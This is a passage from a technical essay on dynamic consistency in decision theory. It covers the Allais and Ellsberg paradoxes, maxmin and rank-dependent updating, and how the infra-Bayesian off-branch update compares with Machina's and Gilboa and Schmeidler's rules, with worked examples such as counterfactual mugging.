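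If the 60 per cent branch paid 0 instead of 4,000, the policies would score 480 for A and 409.6 for B, so the agent would plan to take A and then take it. An expected-utility maximiser who valued money the same way would choose B at every point in both versions, because B's average payoff on the 40 per cent branch is 3,200.

### The Allais paradox as a decision tree

In 1953, Maurice Allais presented two choices that most people make in a way expected utility cannot represent. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets, and the agent chooses between a safe and a risky option before someone draws a ticket.

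| | 1 ticket | 10 tickets | 89 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $1 million | $1 million | c |
| Risky | $0 | $5 million | c |

Most people choose the safe option when c is $1 million, because it makes them certain to be rich. When c is $0, most choose the risky option. Both options pay c on the same 89 tickets, so these choices violate separability.

In the tree form, the agent first learns whether the ticket is one of the 89. If it is, the agent receives c; otherwise, it chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, credits Howard Raiffa with using this tree in 1968 to argue that the usual choices are dynamically inconsistent. The agent faces the same two options at the later choice whatever c was. If it ignores c at that point, it must make the same choice in both trees, and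 so it abandons one of its two plans.

An agent with r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three amounts makes the usual choices.

| | Safe | Risky |
|---|---|---|
| Beforehand, c = $1 million | 1 | 0.9901 |
| Beforehand, c = $0 | 0.0121 | 0.02 |
| On reaching the choice | 1 | 1.65 |

The agent abandons the safe plan when c is $1 million. At the start, the 89 tickets that pay $1 million rank between the two results of the risky option. The gain from $1 million to $5 million has a weight of 0.1² = 0.01, and the loss from $1 million to nothing has a weight of 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. After the 89 tickets are ruled out, the gain has a weight of about 0.83 and the loss about 0.17, so the agent now prefers the risky option.

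*On The Independence Axiom* defends the usual choices by arguing that the 89 tickets provide a guarantee when they pay $1 million but not when they pay $0, so removing them changes the risk the agent faces. This gives the agent a reason for its plans, but it also implies that the agent should remember at the later choice what those tickets would have paid.

Another defence keeps expected utility but describes the outcomes more finely. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person who takes the risky option and wins nothing gets "$0 and regret", because they passed up a certain million. In the tree, anyone who takes the risk at the later choice passes up a certain million, whether c is $1 million or $0. An agent moved by this regret would therefore plan to take the safe option in both trees, and would keep to its plan. When c is $0, it could still choose the risky option if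 it had to choose before the draw and was never offered a certain million. Its choices would then depend on the order of events, contrary to Reduction.

### Ellsberg's urn

The urn with amber, blue and green balls is a recoloured version of an example that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. His urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Suppose drawing a yellow ball pays 1, and an agent told that the ball is not yellow must bet on red or black for a prize of 1. As in the recoloured version, a maxmin agent that updates every distribution separately plans to bet on black but bets on red once it learns that the ball is not yellow.

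The number of black balls, k, can be anything from 0 to 60. The table shows each policy's expected utility for three values of k, and its lowest expected utility over all possible values of k.

| Black balls | Red, before | Black, before | Red, after "not yellow" | Black, after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 30 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 60 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
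| Lowest | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

An agent that knew k, the number of black balls, would be consistent. Both before and after the announcement, it would prefer red if there were no black balls, be indifferent if there were 30, and prefer black if there were 60. For each k, the yellow balls add the same amount, (60 − k)/90, to both policies, so the off-branch term cancels as usual.

The yellow payoff does not cancel in the bottom row because the agent scores each policy by its own worst case. Red's worst urn has no yellow balls, so the yellow payoff adds nothing to red's score, but it raises black's score from 0 to 2/3. If the agent kept each distribution's yellow payoff in the calculation, as the infra-Bayesian update does, black would still be ahead.

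Other rules for ambiguity have the same feature. Choquet expected utility extends the rank-dependent formula to events without known probabilities by replacing r(p) with a number v(E) for each event E, and these numbers need not add up as probabilities do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent assigns 1/3 to red, 1/9 to black, 4/9 to "red or yellow" and 2/3 to "black or yellow". Adding a prize on yellow therefore raises the value of a bet on black by 5/9 but that of a bet on red by only 1/9. With additive probabilities, both increases would equal the probability of yellow.

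### Choosing against a bookie

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, explain reversals of this kind by imagining a bookie who picks a distribution from the agent's set to make the agent do as badly as possible. If the bookie has to pick before the observation, the agent does best to follow the policy with the best worst case at the outset. If he can wait until after the observation, the agent does best to condition every distribution and choose again.

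In the first game of the urn example, the bookie chooses the number of black balls before the draw. In the second game, he can choose it after announcing that the ball is not yellow. An agent that bets on red after the announcement is guarding against an opponent who can still change the proportions. This is a strange thing to guard against, because a real urn's contents are fixed before the draw, although an agent may have other reasons for ignoring the yellow branch.

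Grünwald and Halpern also allow the agent to randomise. After learning "not yellow", the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between red and black, which gives a probability of 1/2 of winning for every k. Red guarantees only 1/3, so the agent would toss the coin, still abandoning its plan to bet on black with certainty.

Sometimes an agent wants to change its plan whatever it observes. Grünwald and Halpern discuss "dilation", in which an agent knows less about something after an observation than it did before. In their example, from Peter Walley, someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second result may depend on the first in any way. Before the first toss, the agent gives heads on the second toss a probability of 1/2. After it sees the first result, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1, since the second toss might always match the first or always differ from it.

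Suppose that between the tosses the agent can either take 0.4 or bet that the second toss will land heads, for a prize of 1. Betting regardless of the first result has an expected value of 0.5 under every distribution, so the maxmin agent plans to do that. But if it sees heads, the worst case for the bet is that the second toss always differs from the first, and if it sees tails, the worst case is that the second toss always matches. Either way, the bet's worst-case expected value is 0, so the agent takes the 0.4. The two worst cases cannot both be true, which the agent took into account when it made the plan.

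### Consequentialism or dynamic consistency

These examples are instances of a general result, which Siniscalchi calls a folk theorem in *Two out of three ain't bad* (2009) because several economists had proved versions of it. A theory of choice under ambiguity cannot allow every attitude to ambiguity and also require both consequentialism and dynamic consistency. It can have any two of the three in full, or all three to a limited degree.

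The proof uses the fact that the two conditions together imply separability. The typical preferences in Ellsberg's example violate separability, because most people would rather bet on red than black when yellow pays nothing, but prefer to bet on black when yellow pays 1.

The argument doesn't depend on maxmin, or on any particular way of updating, but it does have several assumptions.

- The agent satisfies Reduction, so it ranks policies only by what they pay in each state.
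- After the observation, it is indifferent between policies that pay the same in every state that is still possible.
- It expects to make exactly the observations shown in the tree.
- Its earlier ranking violates separability between the observed event and its complement.

Even a rank-dependent agent can keep both conditions if it doesn't satisfy Reduction. Consider again the choice between a sure 3,000 (A) and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000 (B). The agent could value B at 2,560, replace the gamble in the tree with that number, and then evaluate the first stage. The B policy would be worth 2,560 + 0.6² × 1,440 = 3,078.4, so the agent would plan to take A and would carry out its plan. But it would value a 92 per cent chance of 4,000 at 3,385.6 if the chance came in one stage and at 3,078.4 in two.

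Such an agent uses the rank-dependent formula at each stage, but that formula may no longer describe its ranking of whole plans. Sarin and Wakker show that the formula can hold both at each stage and for whole plans only if the agent departs from expected utility in at most one stage. Maxmin is more flexible, because it can hold at both levels even when the agent departs from expected utility at every stage, if the agent's set of priors has a suitable form for the tree.

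The last assumption matters because ambiguity alone doesn't always cause a conflict. Suppose the agent knows that the urn holds twice as many black balls as red ones, but not how many are yellow. Black is then the better bet for every possible number of yellow balls, both before and after the announcement.

Hill challenges the assumption about what the agent expects to observe, using the case of an agent that may also hear nothing. He adds that if the agent does expect to hear only whether the ball is yellow, his version of dynamic consistency requires beliefs that do not produce Ellsberg's preferences. This preserves consistency for agents whose beliefs have the right form. It helps less if someone has heard only that 30 of the 90 balls are red and believes that every division of the rest is possible, because in this tree that person would have to hold different beliefs.

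### The value of information

An expected-utility maximiser has no reason to refuse free information in an ordinary decision tree. It can always act as it would have without the information, and if it acts differently, the change is an improvement by its earlier ranking too. When an agent reverses its plans, the change may be worse by its earlier ranking. The agent with r(p) = p² would pay up to 25.6 to choose between A and B before learning whether it has won the outright prize. The maxmin agent in the coin example would pay up to 0.1 to avoid seeing the first toss.

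Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein used examples of this kind to argue that anyone with Ellsberg's preferences should be embarrassed by those preferences and reconsider them. Siniscalchi replies that the agent is not averse to information as such. Waiting for the announcement means losing its commitment to a plan, which it may reasonably value more than the information.

Adding an option to the urn example separates the two effects. Suppose the agent may report that the ball is not yellow, earning 0.3 if the report is true and losing 1 if it is false. Without the announcement, the agent does best to bet on black and make no report.

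| | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|
| No announcement, bet on black | 0.67 |
| Announcement, with a binding commitment to black | 0.77 |
| Announcement, with a free choice afterwards | 0.63 |

If the agent could commit to a plan, the announcement would be worth 0.10, because it could use the information safely. Without a commitment, it would bet on red after hearing "not yellow", which lowers its score by 0.13. It therefore prefers not to hear the announcement, but would welcome it if someone else placed the bet according to its instructions.

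In his reply, Siniscalchi shows that the refusal makes sense for an agent with these preferences. This does not make the preferences more attractive, and he does not claim that it does. He holds that if an agent has thought carefully about its preferences and still accepts them, critics who find them embarrassing are expressing their own tastes. He makes an exception for naive agents, because they can end up with less in every state than they could have had.

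Dynamic consistency requires that a policy the agent prefers before receiving information remain preferred afterwards, and that a policy it prefers afterwards was also preferred before. Galanis (2021), in *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs*, proves that, under some standard assumptions, an agent always values information if and only if it satisfies the second requirement. The agent with Ellsberg's urn violates this requirement because it prefers red after the announcement but preferred black before.

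Galanis also defines a weaker property, which some ambiguity-averse agents satisfy. Information is weakly valuable if the agent prefers some mixture of its payoffs with and without the information to its payoffs without it. The maxmin agent with Ellsberg's urn doesn't satisfy even this property. If it mixed the payoffs of the two policies, giving red a share a, its worst case would be an urn with 60 black balls, and its score would be (60 − 30a)/90. For any positive a, this is lower than the 2/3 it gets from black alone.

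Hill argues that the usual examples miscalculate the value of information because they leave out what the agent already expected to learn. On his account, an ambiguity-averse agent turns down information only when accepting it would compromise other information the agent would otherwise have received, so the offered information was not free.

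## Storing off-branch expected utility in the update

A maxmin agent that conditions every distribution in its set abandons its plan in Ellsberg's urn because it stops counting the payoff on yellow. It could keep its plan by ranking whole policies under its original set, but it would then have to remember the entire decision tree. In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (who writes online as Diffractor) proposed an update that stores the expected utility of the unrealised branches as a single number for each distribution.

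The update belongs to infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose surroundings are too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe in full. Such an agent might know that every second digit of a sequence is 0 but have no probabilities for the other digits. It represents this knowledge as the set of all probability distributions consistent with it. As adamShimi (2021) explains in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, Kosoy and Appel want guarantees about expected utility. Without probabilities over the set, they can guarantee only a policy's expected utility under the worst distribution in the set.

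### Measures with a number attached

A measure m gives each state a weight of zero or more. Unlike probabilities, the weights need not sum to 1. For a payoff function f, with utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1, m(f) is the sum of m(s) × f(s) over all states s.

An a-measure is a pair (m, b), where b is a number at or above zero. Its value for f is m(f) + b. Before any observation, m is normally a probability distribution and b is 0. Afterwards, m covers the states that are still possible, and b holds the expected utility from those that are not. An agent with a set of a-measures scores f by the lowest value in the set:

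V(f) = lowest m(f) + b.

If every m is a probability distribution and every b is 0, this is maxmin expected utility.

Different sets can give the same score to every payoff function. For example, adding a mixture of two of its pairs to a set changes no score, because the value of the mixture always lies between the values of the two pairs. Kosoy and Appel therefore add every pair that leaves all scores unchanged, so that each way of scoring corresponds to exactly one set. Some of the added pairs have negative weights in m, offset by a large enough b, but the agent can ignore these when it calculates scores. The set must also score a payoff of 0 everywhere as 0 and a payoff of 1 everywhere as 1. A set that meets these conditions and a technical continuity condition is an infradistribution.

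One can also describe an infradistribution by its scores alone. The scores never fall when a payoff rises, and a mixture of two payoff functions scores at least as much as the same mixture of their separate scores. Kosoy and Appel prove that every sufficiently continuous scoring rule that has these properties, and scores constant payoffs of 0 and 1 as 0 and 1, comes from exactly one infradistribution. An ordinary probability distribution is the special case in which the score of a mixture always equals the mixture of the scores.

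### The update step by step

Suppose the agent observes L, and let g be the payoff its policy would have given outside L. The agent updates each pair in three steps.

1. It cuts m down to L, by setting the weights outside L to zero and leaving the others as they are.
2. It adds to b the expected utility that m gave to g outside L.
3. It subtracts one number from every b and then divides every m and b by another, so that payoffs of 0 and 1 on L again score 0 and 1.

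V(f, g) is the prior score of a policy that yields f on L and g outside it. In the third step, the agent subtracts V(0, g) from V(f, g) and divides the result by V(1, g) − V(0, g).

The first step leaves out the usual rescaling of each distribution. To see why, suppose a vet tests an animal for an infection and has two theories but no probabilities for them. On theory A, the infection is common, the test is positive with probability 0.5, and treating an animal that tests positive has utility 0.9. On theory B, the test is positive with probability 0.02, and a positive result reflects a disorder that makes the treatment fatal, so treating has utility 0. On either theory, leaving an animal that tests positive untreated has utility 0.5, and a negative result has utility 1.

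Before the test, the policy of treating a positive animal has an expected utility of 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 on theory A and 0 + 0.98 = 0.98 on theory B. Leaving it untreated has an expected utility of 0.75 on theory A and 0.99 on theory B. The worst-case values are 0.95 for treating and 0.75 for not treating, so the vet plans to treat. The table shows what happens after a positive test if the vet keeps or drops different parts of the calculation.

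| What the vet keeps after a positive test | Treat | Leave | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities only | 0 | 0.5 | Leave |
| Unnormalised measures, without b | 0 | 0.01 | Leave |
| Conditional probabilities, with b | 0.98 | 1.00 | Leave |
| Unnormalised measures, with b | 0.95 | 0.75 | Treat |

If the vet conditions each theory separately, theory B counts as much as theory A, although A gave the result 25 times the probability that B did. Keeping the measures unnormalised preserves this difference. But unnormalised measures alone make theory B the worst case for both options, because almost all of B's expected utility came from negative tests, which the calculation now omits. To recover the plan, the vet needs both the unnormalised measures and the expected utility from negative tests.

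In the third step, V(0, g) is 0.5 and V(1, g) is 1. Treating therefore scores (0.95 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.9, and leaving scores 0.5.

### Why the plan survives

After the first two steps, the value of a pair for f is the expected utility of f on L, plus that of g outside L, plus the old b. The original pair gave exactly this value to the policy that pays f on L and g outside it. The lowest such value is therefore V(f, g), and after the third step the updated score is

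V(f | L, g) = [V(f, g) − V(0, g)] / [V(1, g) − V(0, g)].

Neither V(0, g) nor the denominator depends on f. If the denominator is positive, the update only shifts and rescales the prior scores, so for any two options f and h,

V(f | L, g) ≥ V(h | L, g) exactly when V(f, g) ≥ V(h, g).

This is the definition of dynamic consistency for policies that agree outside L.

The argument doesn't use the minimum, so the formula works for other rules too. Consider the rank-dependent agent that has a 60 per cent chance of 4,000 and otherwise chooses between A, a sure 3,000, and B, an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. It scored the policy of choosing A at 3,360 and the policy of choosing B at 3,385.6. Replacing the choice with a payoff of 0 would give a score of 1,440, and replacing it with a sure 4,000 would give 4,000. On a scale where 4,000 counts as 1, the updated scores are 1,920/2,560 = 0.75 for A and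 1,945.6/2,560 = 0.76 for B. The agent therefore still chooses B after failing to win the first 4,000.

Consistency alone is thus easy to obtain if the agent may go back to its prior ranking. With a-measures it doesn't have to, because the updated scores again come from a set of pairs, which the agent can store and update when it learns something else. If g stays the same, learning L and then M has the same effect as learning both at once.

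The rule also covers observations that do not exclude any state. If L(s) is the probability that state s would produce the observation, the agent multiplies m(s) by L(s) and adds m(s) × (1 − L(s)) × g(s) to b.

### Bayes' rule and the case where nothing matters

Suppose the set contains only a probability distribution P with b = 0. As in the cancellation proof, V(f, g) is then P(L) × EU(f | L) plus an off-branch term that does not depend on f. Subtracting V(0, g) removes that term, and dividing by the denominator, which equals P(L), leaves EU(f | L). This is the same score that Bayes' rule gives, and it does not depend on g.

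The division fails if V(1, g) = V(0, g). With a single distribution, this happens only if P(L) is zero, but with a set it can happen even if some distributions give L a high probability. Suppose the vet adds a theory C, on which the test is never positive and every animal is worth 0.3 because of an incurable disease. Every policy now scores 0.3 in the worst case, so the divisor is zero after a positive result. The vet was already indifferent between treating and leaving, so there is also no plan to preserve.

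Kosoy and Appel reduce this problem by letting the agent put probabilities on several infradistributions, each serving as a hypothesis. The agent's score for a policy is the probability-weighted average of the policy's scores under the hypotheses. After an observation, the agent updates each hypothesis separately and multiplies its probability by that hypothesis's value of V(1, g) − V(0, g), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. For a hypothesis that is a single distribution, this multiplier is the probability of the observation, as in Bayes' rule.

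If the vet treats theory C as a separate hypothesis with a weight of 0.1, the theory's multiplier is 0, so it drops out after a positive test and the vet chooses by theories A and B. A hypothesis under which the agent's actions make no difference can therefore paralyse the agent if it belongs to the same set as the other hypotheses, but not if the agent gives it its own probability below 1.

### Ellsberg's urn with the yellow payoff kept

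Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, so the probability p of drawing black can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The agent has learned that the drawn ball is not yellow and must bet on red or black for a prize of 1.

If yellow would have paid 1, each updated pair has weights of 1/3 on red and p on black, with b = 2/3 − p. A bet on black is worth p + (2/3 − p) = 2/3, whatever p is. A bet on red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − p), which falls to 1/3 when p is 2/3. The third step changes nothing, because V(0, g) is 0 and V(1, g) is 1. The agent therefore bets on black, as it planned.

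If yellow would have paid 0, every b is 0. A bet on red is worth 1/3, and a bet on black is worth p, which is 0 in the worst case. A certain prize of 1 after "not yellow" is worth 1/3 + p, which is 1/3 in the worst case. The agent divides each bet's worst-case value by this 1/3, so red scores 1 and black scores 0.

More generally, if yellow pays x, the updated scores are 1/(1 + 2x) for red and 2x/(1 + 2x) for black.

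| Payoff on yellow | Red, before | Black, before | Red, after "not yellow" | Black, after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

In every row the agent hears the same announcement and faces the same two bets. It chooses red if yellow would have paid less than 1/2 and black if yellow would have paid more. This violates consequentialism, because the agent's choice depends on a payoff it can no longer receive.

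The score of 1 for red in the top row means that a bet on red has the same worst case as a certain prize, not that the agent is sure of winning. The worst cases match because both are worth 1/3 beforehand if the urn holds no black balls. The agent would be indifferent between them, even though the certain prize is better for every urn that contains black balls. Maxmin already produced this indifference before the draw, and a consistent update has to preserve it.

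### What the agent has to know and remember

Two people who share a prior and update by conditioning reach the same beliefs from the same evidence, even if they want different things. Infra-Bayesian agents might not, because calculating b requires a utility function and a policy for the branches that did not occur, and the updated set therefore depends on both.

The weights on hypotheses depend on payoffs too. Suppose an agent gives a weight of one half to Ellsberg's urn and one half to the hypothesis that the urn holds 30 red, 20 black and 40 yellow balls. The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow. The second hypothesis has a multiplier of 5/9, the probability of this news. If yellow pays 0, Ellsberg's urn has a multiplier of 1/3 and its weight falls to about 0.38. If yellow pays 1, its multiplier is 1 and its weight rises to about 0.64. The weights measure how much the agent has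 at stake under a hypothesis as well as how probable the hypothesis is, so one cannot read them as degrees of belief.

This takes much less memory than keeping the whole tree, because the agent needs only the measures on the states that are still possible and one number for each measure. It can discard any amount that all the b terms share, since the third step would remove it. If the vet's two theories had implied the same off-branch expected utility, it would not have affected the choice.

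The compression discards the information about how b was calculated. If the agent's tastes change, or if it realises that it would have acted differently on a lost branch, it cannot correct b without going back to the prior.

The agent must also compute b. According to adamShimi, an infra-Bayesian agent can work out its decisions as they arise and still match the commitment it would ideally have made at the start, but computing off-branch utility remains a problem. Computing b takes one multiplication per theory in the vet's case, but in a long tree it depends on what the agent would have done at every decision point on the lost branches.

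### Machina's conditional preferences

Economists had been preserving plans in a similar way since the 1980s. Machina argued in 1989 that an agent with non-separable preferences should not treat a risk it has borne as irrelevant just because the risk did not materialise. Having borne the risk can affect what the agent wants next, much as having eaten part of a meal can affect what someone wants to eat next. The agent should therefore compare its remaining options together with the forgone part of the original gamble.

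Wakker (1997) discusses Machina's best-known example in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, but prefers tossing a coin to either because it is fairer. She announces that Abigail will get the treat on heads and Benjamin on tails. The coin lands heads, and Benjamin asks for another toss.

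If the mother ignored what would have happened on tails, she would agree to a second toss, because she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat outright. She would have the same reason to toss again after every result. If she still counts the tails branch, on which Benjamin would have received the treat, giving it to Abigail completes a procedure that was fair to both. A second toss would mean that Benjamin had a three-quarters chance from the start.

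Machina's method gives the mother a clear answer because she had announced what she would do on tails. When an agent has several options on an unrealised branch, it must decide which of them to count, and Wakker shows that this decision can change how it ranks its remaining options. In his example, a fair chance event leads to one of two choices. On the first branch, the agent chooses among X, an even chance of $112; Y, an even chance of $100; and Z, a sure $40. On the second, it chooses between A, an even chance of $100, and B, a sure $40. A rank-dependent rule with values estimated from experiments scores the six plans as follows.

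| | With A on the other branch | With B on the other branch |
|---|---|---|
| X: even chance of $112 | 26.0 | 25.6 |
| Y: even chance of $100 | 24.2 | 23.9 |
| Z: sure $40 | 23.9 | 25.7 |

The best plan is X with A. If the agent reaches the first branch and uses what Wakker calls committed updating, it holds A fixed and ranks X above Y and Y above Z. If it uses his alternative, strategic updating, it pairs each remaining option with the forgone choice that gives that option the highest score. Z then ranks above Y, with 25.7 against 24.2. Under both methods, the agent should take X.

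Wakker defends the strategic method because the committed ranking of Y and Z depends on whether X is available. Without X, the agent would have planned to choose Z on this branch and B on the other, so it has no reason to hold A fixed. He accepts committed updating for an agent that expected to have X and learns only on arrival that it is missing, because that agent would have chosen A. He also suspects that the mother's case appeals to us because of fairness and her announcement, neither of which concerns attitudes to risk.

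The infra-Bayesian update is a form of committed updating, since the agent fixes g before it compares its options. If g comes from the best policy, the rest of that policy also scores best after the update. But a bad choice of g can lead the agent to a worse policy. If it held B fixed in Wakker's example, it would choose Z, for 25.7, and miss the best plan. An agent on the second branch that held Z fixed would choose B, so each choice would seem justified given the other. Dynamic consistency preserves the ranking of policies that share g, but it doesn't help the agent find the right g. Wakker concludes that without expected utility, an agent cannot solve its problem on one branch before solving it on the others.

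He also discusses an argument by Border and Segal that committed updating leads back to expected utility in the long run. As time passes, the agent's present situation becomes less and less probable under its prior. If the agent holds its forgone strategy fixed and its scoring rule is smooth, small changes in a lottery have nearly linear effects on the score. The agent's choices on a very improbable branch therefore resemble those of an expected-utility maximiser. Wakker shows that this need not happen under strategic updating when there are several forgone strategies.

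The argument also doesn't apply to maxmin, because maxmin's scores are not smooth. If the agent reaches Ellsberg's urn with a known probability q and otherwise receives 0.5, any bet on the urn scores 0.5(1 − q) plus q times the score it would have if q were 1, so the ranking of the bets is the same however small q is.

### Gilboa and Schmeidler's updating rules

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993), in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, applied the same idea to ambiguity. They consider a family of rules, one for each payoff the agent might assume outside the observed event. After observing the event, the agent ranks two options as it would have ranked them beforehand if both had yielded that payoff outside the event.

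Two members of the family have simple formulas. Let v(A) be the prior score of a bet that pays 1 on A and 0 otherwise, and suppose the agent learns L. If it assumes the worst payoff outside L, its updated score for a bet on an event A inside L is

v(A) / v(L).

If it assumes the best payoff outside L, the updated score is

[v(A or not-L) − v(not-L)] / [1 − v(not-L)].

This second formula is the Dempster–Shafer rule, which statisticians had already used for beliefs that do not add up like probabilities. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* credits Gilboa and Schmeidler with deriving it from axioms about preferences, and itself derives the rival rule, which conditions every distribution in the set, from axioms of the same kind.

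Both formulas are special cases of the infra-Bayesian update. The first sets g to 0 everywhere, and the second sets it to 1. In the urn example, the first formula therefore counts yellow as 0 and gives (1/3)/(1/3) = 1 for red and 0 for black. The second counts yellow as 1 and gives 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black, since v(yellow) is 0.

Gilboa and Schmeidler also define maximum likelihood rules for agents with several probability distributions. The agent keeps only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability, and conditions them on the observation. In Ellsberg's urn, "not yellow" is most probable if there are no yellow balls, so the agent concludes that 60 balls are black and scores red at 1/3 and black at 2/3. The Dempster–Shafer rule gives the same scores, but the agent reaches them by assuming it would have won on yellow. Gilboa and Schmeidler find that the two approaches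 coincide for agents that both theories can describe.

In most problems, however, the payoff on the lost branch is neither the best possible nor the worst. According to Wang (2003), Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent must assume either the best or the worst payoff there if its updated preferences are always to fit Choquet expected utility.

Ellsberg's urn shows what goes wrong in between. Suppose yellow would have paid 1/2, and the agent now considers an option that pays r on red and b on black. Its updated score is r/2 plus the smaller of b and 1/2. A bet that pays only on black therefore scores 1/2 whether it pays 1/2 or 1. Under Choquet expected utility, or maxmin with ordinary distributions, doubling every payoff would double the score.

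The agent gains nothing from the larger prize because its worst case changes. If black pays less than yellow would have paid, the worst case is an urn full of black balls. If black pays more, the worst case is an urn with none, so the size of the prize on black no longer matters.

Two a-measures are enough to represent these scores. One has weight 1/2 on red and 0 on black, with b = 1/2. The other has weight 1/2 on red and 1 on black, with b = 0. No set of ordinary distributions with b = 0 could represent the same scores.

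### How much was new in 2020

Kosoy and Appel originally counted their dynamically consistent update among the parts of the theory they had not found in earlier work. adamShimi reports that they learned of the main books on imprecise probability only after finishing most of the research. Kosoy later acknowledged that the correct rule already appears in Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 paper, which represents beliefs by rankings of actions instead of a-measures. She considered the two versions equivalent and saw the main novelty as combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting.

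Her concession is right about the rule itself, and Machina had used the same principle for known probabilities. But the new representation is still useful, because an agent that starts with a set of distributions can update on any off-branch payoff, store the result in the same format, and update again. It can also weigh several such sets against one another. With the earlier methods, an agent facing an intermediate payoff on the unrealised branch would have had to adopt preferences outside its original class or return to the prior for each new comparison.

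### Updating in later work on learning

Brittany Gelb's restatement of the theory, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, introduces most of the material without off-branch terms. It starts with credal sets, which are closed, convex sets of ordinary probability distributions, and covers more general objects only in its fifth and last part.

Much of the restatement concerns supra-MDPs. In an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state, whereas in a supra-MDP they fix only a credal set. For problems with a finite number of steps, Gelb gives an algorithm that finds a best policy that depends only on the current state and the time. An agent following this policy doesn't need to remember what it would have received on other branches. Ellsberg's urn is different because one unknown number of black balls governs both the branch that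 occurred and the one that did not.

*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* also covers known bounds on regret in supra-MDPs. Regret is how far an agent falls short of what it could have guaranteed if it had known the right hypothesis from the start. Kosoy has reported bounds for a simpler class of problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. Over n rounds, total regret grows roughly as the square root of n, so the average regret per round approaches zero. If the best action is clearly better than the others, total regret grows only as the logarithm of n.

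Kosoy defends dynamic consistency for learning agents by arguing that regret is measured from the standpoint of the prior, so an algorithm designed to keep regret low should stay consistent with that standpoint. But she doubts that the theory needed an elegant update rule to obtain its guarantees, and thinks that good learning algorithms matter more in practice. She also suspects that in some supra-MDPs an agent could remember only its current state and lose little expected utility.

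## Using the off-branch update when the environment predicts the agent

In Ellsberg's urn, the agent's bet affects neither the chance of yellow nor what yellow would have paid. When the environment predicts the agent, as in Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging, the agent's choice on one branch can change the probabilities or payoffs of other branches. Kosoy and Appel's update can handle these cases if the agent's beliefs specify how events depend on its policy.

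### A set of measures for each policy

*Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, part of the series that introduced the update, gives the agent a separate set of a-measures for each policy, defined over histories (sequences of actions and observations). A policy's score is the lowest value of m(f) + b in its set, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest score.

In counterfactual mugging, the set for paying contains one distribution, with an even chance of losing $100 on tails or receiving $10,000 on heads. The set for refusing also contains one distribution, in which the agent gets nothing on either heads or tails. If the agent were unsure how reliable Omega is, each set would contain several distributions.

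After an observation, the agent holds fixed what it would do on other branches and compares the ways it could continue on this one. For each continuation, it updates the set for the complete policy as before, but shifts and rescales the scores by the same two numbers for every continuation. The result is

prior score of the complete policy = c + k × updated score of the continuation.

Here c is the lowest prior score any continuation would give if the remaining branch always paid 0, and c + k is the highest prior score any continuation would give if that branch always paid 1. Since c and k are the same for every continuation, the two rankings agree whenever k is positive.

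This extends the earlier consistency result, which covered only options with the same payoffs on the lost branches. The payoffs there may now differ, because a predictor may respond to the agent's choice, but the agent's own actions on those branches must still be the same. The cancellation proof for expected utility had to exclude such cases.

If the agent's beliefs contain a single environment that responds to its policy, this procedure chooses the same policy as UDT. With several such environments, it chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected utility. The proof assumes that what the agent would do in the very distant future has little effect on what happens now. In a repeated version of Newcomb's problem, for example, this allows a predictor that fills the box if the agent will take one box in each of the next 100 rounds, but rules out one that fills it only if the agent will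 do so forever. The theory also doesn't cover the absent-minded driver problem, because it assumes that an agent knows its own history.

### Where the value of paying is stored

A reader learning the theory expected that, in Parfit's hitchhiker, the harm of being stranded would appear as negative off-branch utility. Appel replied with a calculation in which the off-branch term is zero. In this calculation, the driver's predictions are 99 per cent accurate, death has utility 0, surviving and paying has utility 0.4, and surviving without paying has utility 0.5.

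The agent survives with probability 0.99 if its policy is to pay and 0.01 if its policy is to refuse. When it learns "I am alive", the agent removes the histories in which it dies and adds their expected utility to b. That expected utility is 0 for both policies, so before rescaling, paying scores 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 and refusing scores 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

The agent therefore pays, because the measure for refusing still has a total weight of only 0.01. If the agent had conditioned each policy's distribution separately, it would have given survival a probability of 1 under both policies and refused, because refusing would score 0.5 and paying 0.4. With the common rescaling, it divides both scores by 0.99, so paying still scores much higher.

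The off-branch term is zero only because death is the worst possible outcome. Suppose somebody else would eventually have found the stranded agent, an outcome with utility 0.45. The term would then be 0.01 × 0.45 = 0.0045 for paying and 0.99 × 0.45 = 0.4455 for refusing, so the totals would be 0.4005 and 0.4505. The agent would correctly refuse, since being stranded would now be better than paying for the lift. If it left out the off-branch term, it would still pay.

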